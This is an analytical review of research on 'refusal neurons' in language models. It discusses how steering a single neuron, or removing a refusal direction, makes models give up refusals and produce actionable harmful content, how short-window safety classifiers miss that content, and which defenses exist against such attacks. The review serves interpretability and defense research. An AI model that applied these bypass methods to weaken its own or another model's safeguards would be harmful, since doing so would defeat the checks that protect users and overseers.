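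The intervals cover only the sampling error from Liu's choice of requests. They don't account for judge errors or the upward bias from scoring each neuron at the dose and reply length where it did best. If a neuron's true rate were 70% at five doses and the results were independent, the best of the five would average about 81%. The real inflation is probably smaller, because Liu used the same requests each time. Liu's margin of error is as high as 19 points, compared with about 4 for Eswar and colleagues, who tested 500 harmful prompts per category.

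Liu also reports that actionable content was concentrated in two subject areas. Neurons A and B produced it on 21 of 24 requests, so those areas probably made up most of the set, and the rates may not apply to other kinds of request. Liu, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, is the paper's only author, and no one else seems to have repeated the audit as of early December 2026.

### Actionable content comes late

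Liu also judged the replies at different lengths. After 32 tokens, the model had typically begun to answer the request but had given nothing usable. For the neurons that led to actionable content, the rate of actionable replies levelled off only after about 96 to 128 tokens and stayed level up to 256.

Some delay is unavoidable, because specific details take more words than an opening phrase. The flat stretch up to 256 tokens is also less informative than it looks, because each longer reply contains the shorter one and so keeps any actionable content that has already appeared.

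Still, the delay can make short tests wrong in two ways. A classifier designed to detect the first sign of harm flagged replies within 16 tokens, at which point the strict judge found nothing actionable. A strict judge given only the first 32 tokens would have missed most of the actionable content.

### Selecting a behaviour or computing it

A neuron's write vector is the same on every prompt, so the details of answers to 24 different requests must come from the rest of the model. The arithmetic neuron is a simpler example, because one fixed vector makes Llama answer "3 + 4 =" with 12 and other sums with their own products. Liu concludes that a neuron selects a behaviour that later layers carry out. Alternatively, the neuron may compute a weak version of the behaviour itself, which the push strengthens.

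Liu derives predictions from each account:

| Test | If the neuron computes the behaviour | If the neuron selects it | Result for refusal neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the write | Along the direction that separates refusing from complying | Nearly at right angles to it | Nearly at right angles in two neurons |
| Effect on the next token | Visible at once | Near zero, with the flip developing over the reply | Visible at once in two neurons |
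| Equal pushes on several neurons | Effects add up | Pushes conflict | They conflict, but a tuned pair adds up |
| After the push stops | The change persists | Refusal returns unless the reply is already committed | Refusal returned with one neuron, not with another |

These results don't separate the two accounts as clearly as Liu suggests. The right angles are evidence against the idea that a neuron directly promotes compliance. But a neuron that computes an earlier step, such as whether the request is harmful, could also have an output at right angles to the direction for the final choice between refusing and complying.

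The next-token result goes against Liu's original prediction, since two refusal neurons switched the first token from refusing to complying near their measured triggers. Liu now separates behaviours that can flip at the first token from those that need several tokens, such as multiplication.

Pushing two neurons equally hard would probably make them conflict under either account. If each neuron adds a vector 1.2 times as long as the residual stream, and the two vectors are at right angles, their sum is 1.7 times as long as the stream, which is enough to ruin the text in most of Liu's models. But the effects of two neurons can add up, since non-refusals rose from 83% to 100% when Liu tuned the pushes on two neurons in Qwen2.5-3B.

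The release test does not show whether the neuron selects a behaviour or computes it, either. A neuron that computed the behaviour could also stop contributing when the push ended, and the text already written could sustain the change in either case. The best argument for selection is still that one fixed vector leads to a different, suitable answer on each prompt.

That argument does not settle how the neuron's write affects later layers. The push could make the model represent a harmful request as harmless, or it could block the start of a refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Liu favours the first explanation, based on a comparison of base and instruct models. In two Qwen neurons, later training left the write vector almost unchanged, but the difference in the neuron's response to harmful and harmless prompts grew by factors of 4 and 1,650. The arithmetic neuron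 showed no such growth. Liu thinks training makes the model rely on this signal, and that the push imitates it.

The factor of 1,650 may be so large mainly because the base model's difference was close to zero, and in the published Llama neuron, training changed the write vector itself. Liu presents the idea as an interpretation, not an established mechanism. Researchers could test it by checking whether a steered model still represents the request as harmful, as a jailbroken model can.

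### What a flip shows about ordinary refusals

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to explain what an intervention can establish. If changing an activation changes whether a model refuses, the researcher has shown that this intervention affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that they have found the refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks.

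Liu reports steering the six neurons but not ablating them, so it is still unknown whether the model needs any of them to refuse. Most neurons write so little in ordinary use that removing one should barely change the stream. The published neuron may be an exception, because even without steering, the stream has a cosine of 0.36 with that neuron's write vector, compared with about 0 for most neurons. But Liu measured this on generic text, and other components may write in the same direction, so the measurement does not show that the neuron's ordinary activity contributes to refusal.

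Liu's pushes also don't show that a normal activation would be enough to stop a refusal. At a typical refusal trigger of 0.45, the push leaves the stream with a cosine of 0.89 to its original direction. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) measured ordinary variation at certain token positions in Gemma 3 and found that 95% of pairs of streams had a cosine of at least 0.997. Its interventions stayed above 0.99. The models and positions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a refusal push can be far outside the normal range.

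A push that large can work without recreating any state the model enters on its own. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* tested this with directions for changing verbs to the past tense and for translating into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the natural change in the stream for past tense and 26 times as long for Spanish. When shortened to the natural length, they had less than 2% of the effect of copying in the target activations at every remaining layer, compared with 54% and 82% at full length.

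The refusal direction has passed a stricter test of whether a model normally uses it than any single neuron has. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, disabled a set of connections that feed the direction in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On harmful prompts, the average log-odds of refusing fell from 4.9 to −9.7. They then restored only the residual stream's component along the refusal direction, and the log-odds rose to 4.1, recovering 94% of the loss. Disabling random sets of connections had little effect.

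Part of this result follows from the design, because the connections were chosen for their effect on that component. The paper doesn't claim that all ordinary refusal depends on one direction. Steering along a direction also worked well for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. But replacing the component along that direction accounted for less than a third of the ordinary difference in behaviour, so successful steering does not prove that the model normally uses the direction.

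An intervention may also work best somewhere other than where the behaviour normally arises. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) found that, in one model, the layers that most strongly promoted the repeated token were not the ones where an edit best prevented the loop.

Liu found that, in one model, strongly changing the activation of any one of three neurons was enough to produce actionable content on most of the tested requests. This does not show that refusal is stored in those neurons.

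It is also uncertain whether refusal neurons affect only refusal. Liu tested random neurons as controls for the switches to Chinese and to multiplication, but reports no such control for actionable content. Many refusal neurons work only when pushed in one direction, which is evidence against general disruption, but some work in both. Liu also found that 44 of 45 pairs of refusal and arithmetic neurons had write vectors no more aligned than random pairs. Although this shows that the two kinds of neuron write in different directions, pushing a refusal neuron could still change the model's arithmetic or its replies to harmless requests.

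### Whether safety training creates a bottleneck

Kazemi and colleagues instead conclude that safety training is not robustly spread across a model's weights, and that individual neurons mediate refusal. They found the same weakness in models of up to 70 billion parameters, which supports their interpretation because the weakness is evidently not limited to small models.

Work on larger sets of neurons also supports the view that refusal is concentrated in a small share of a model's neurons. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) cites several studies in which removing 1% to 5% of neurons badly weakened safety but did little harm to general ability. It proposes gradually removing safety-critical neurons and retraining the model so that the safety behaviour spreads to other neurons. *NeuronGuard* has a similar aim, and the training in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* made models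 harder to jailbreak by ablation. Such training should have had little to improve if refusal were already spread evenly.

But a single neuron can override a behaviour that is spread across many neurons. Suppose refusal is spread evenly across 1,000 neurons, each adding 0.01 to a score, and the model refuses whenever the total is above 0. The total is normally 10, and zeroing one neuron lowers it only to 9.99. Forcing that neuron to contribute −11 instead lowers the total to −1.01, and the model complies.

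Whether the model normally uses a neuron to refuse matters more to a developer than to an attacker. An attacker with the weights can exploit the neuron either way, though they can already remove the refusal direction instead. A developer needs to know which weakness the model has. Spreading refusal over more neurons protects against losing a few of them, but may not protect against one neuron making a very large change to the residual stream. Limiting how far a single neuron can move the stream, as Gemma's normalization does, addresses the second weakness, but doesn't stop an attacker who changes the stream directly.

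Not every model seems to have a bottleneck that is easy to find. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested three refusal directions in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Removing a direction computed at the end of the prompt reversed only 4% of refusals on new requests while keeping the text coherent. Removing one computed at the last token of the model's reasoning reversed none. Removing one averaged over the reasoning stopped 88% of refusals, but only by making the text incoherent. The study concludes that refusal in this model is distributed. It tested only three directions, all computed from averages, so another direction, or a single neuron pushed hard, might still work. However, removing the same kind of direction was enough to stop most refusals in the older chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied.
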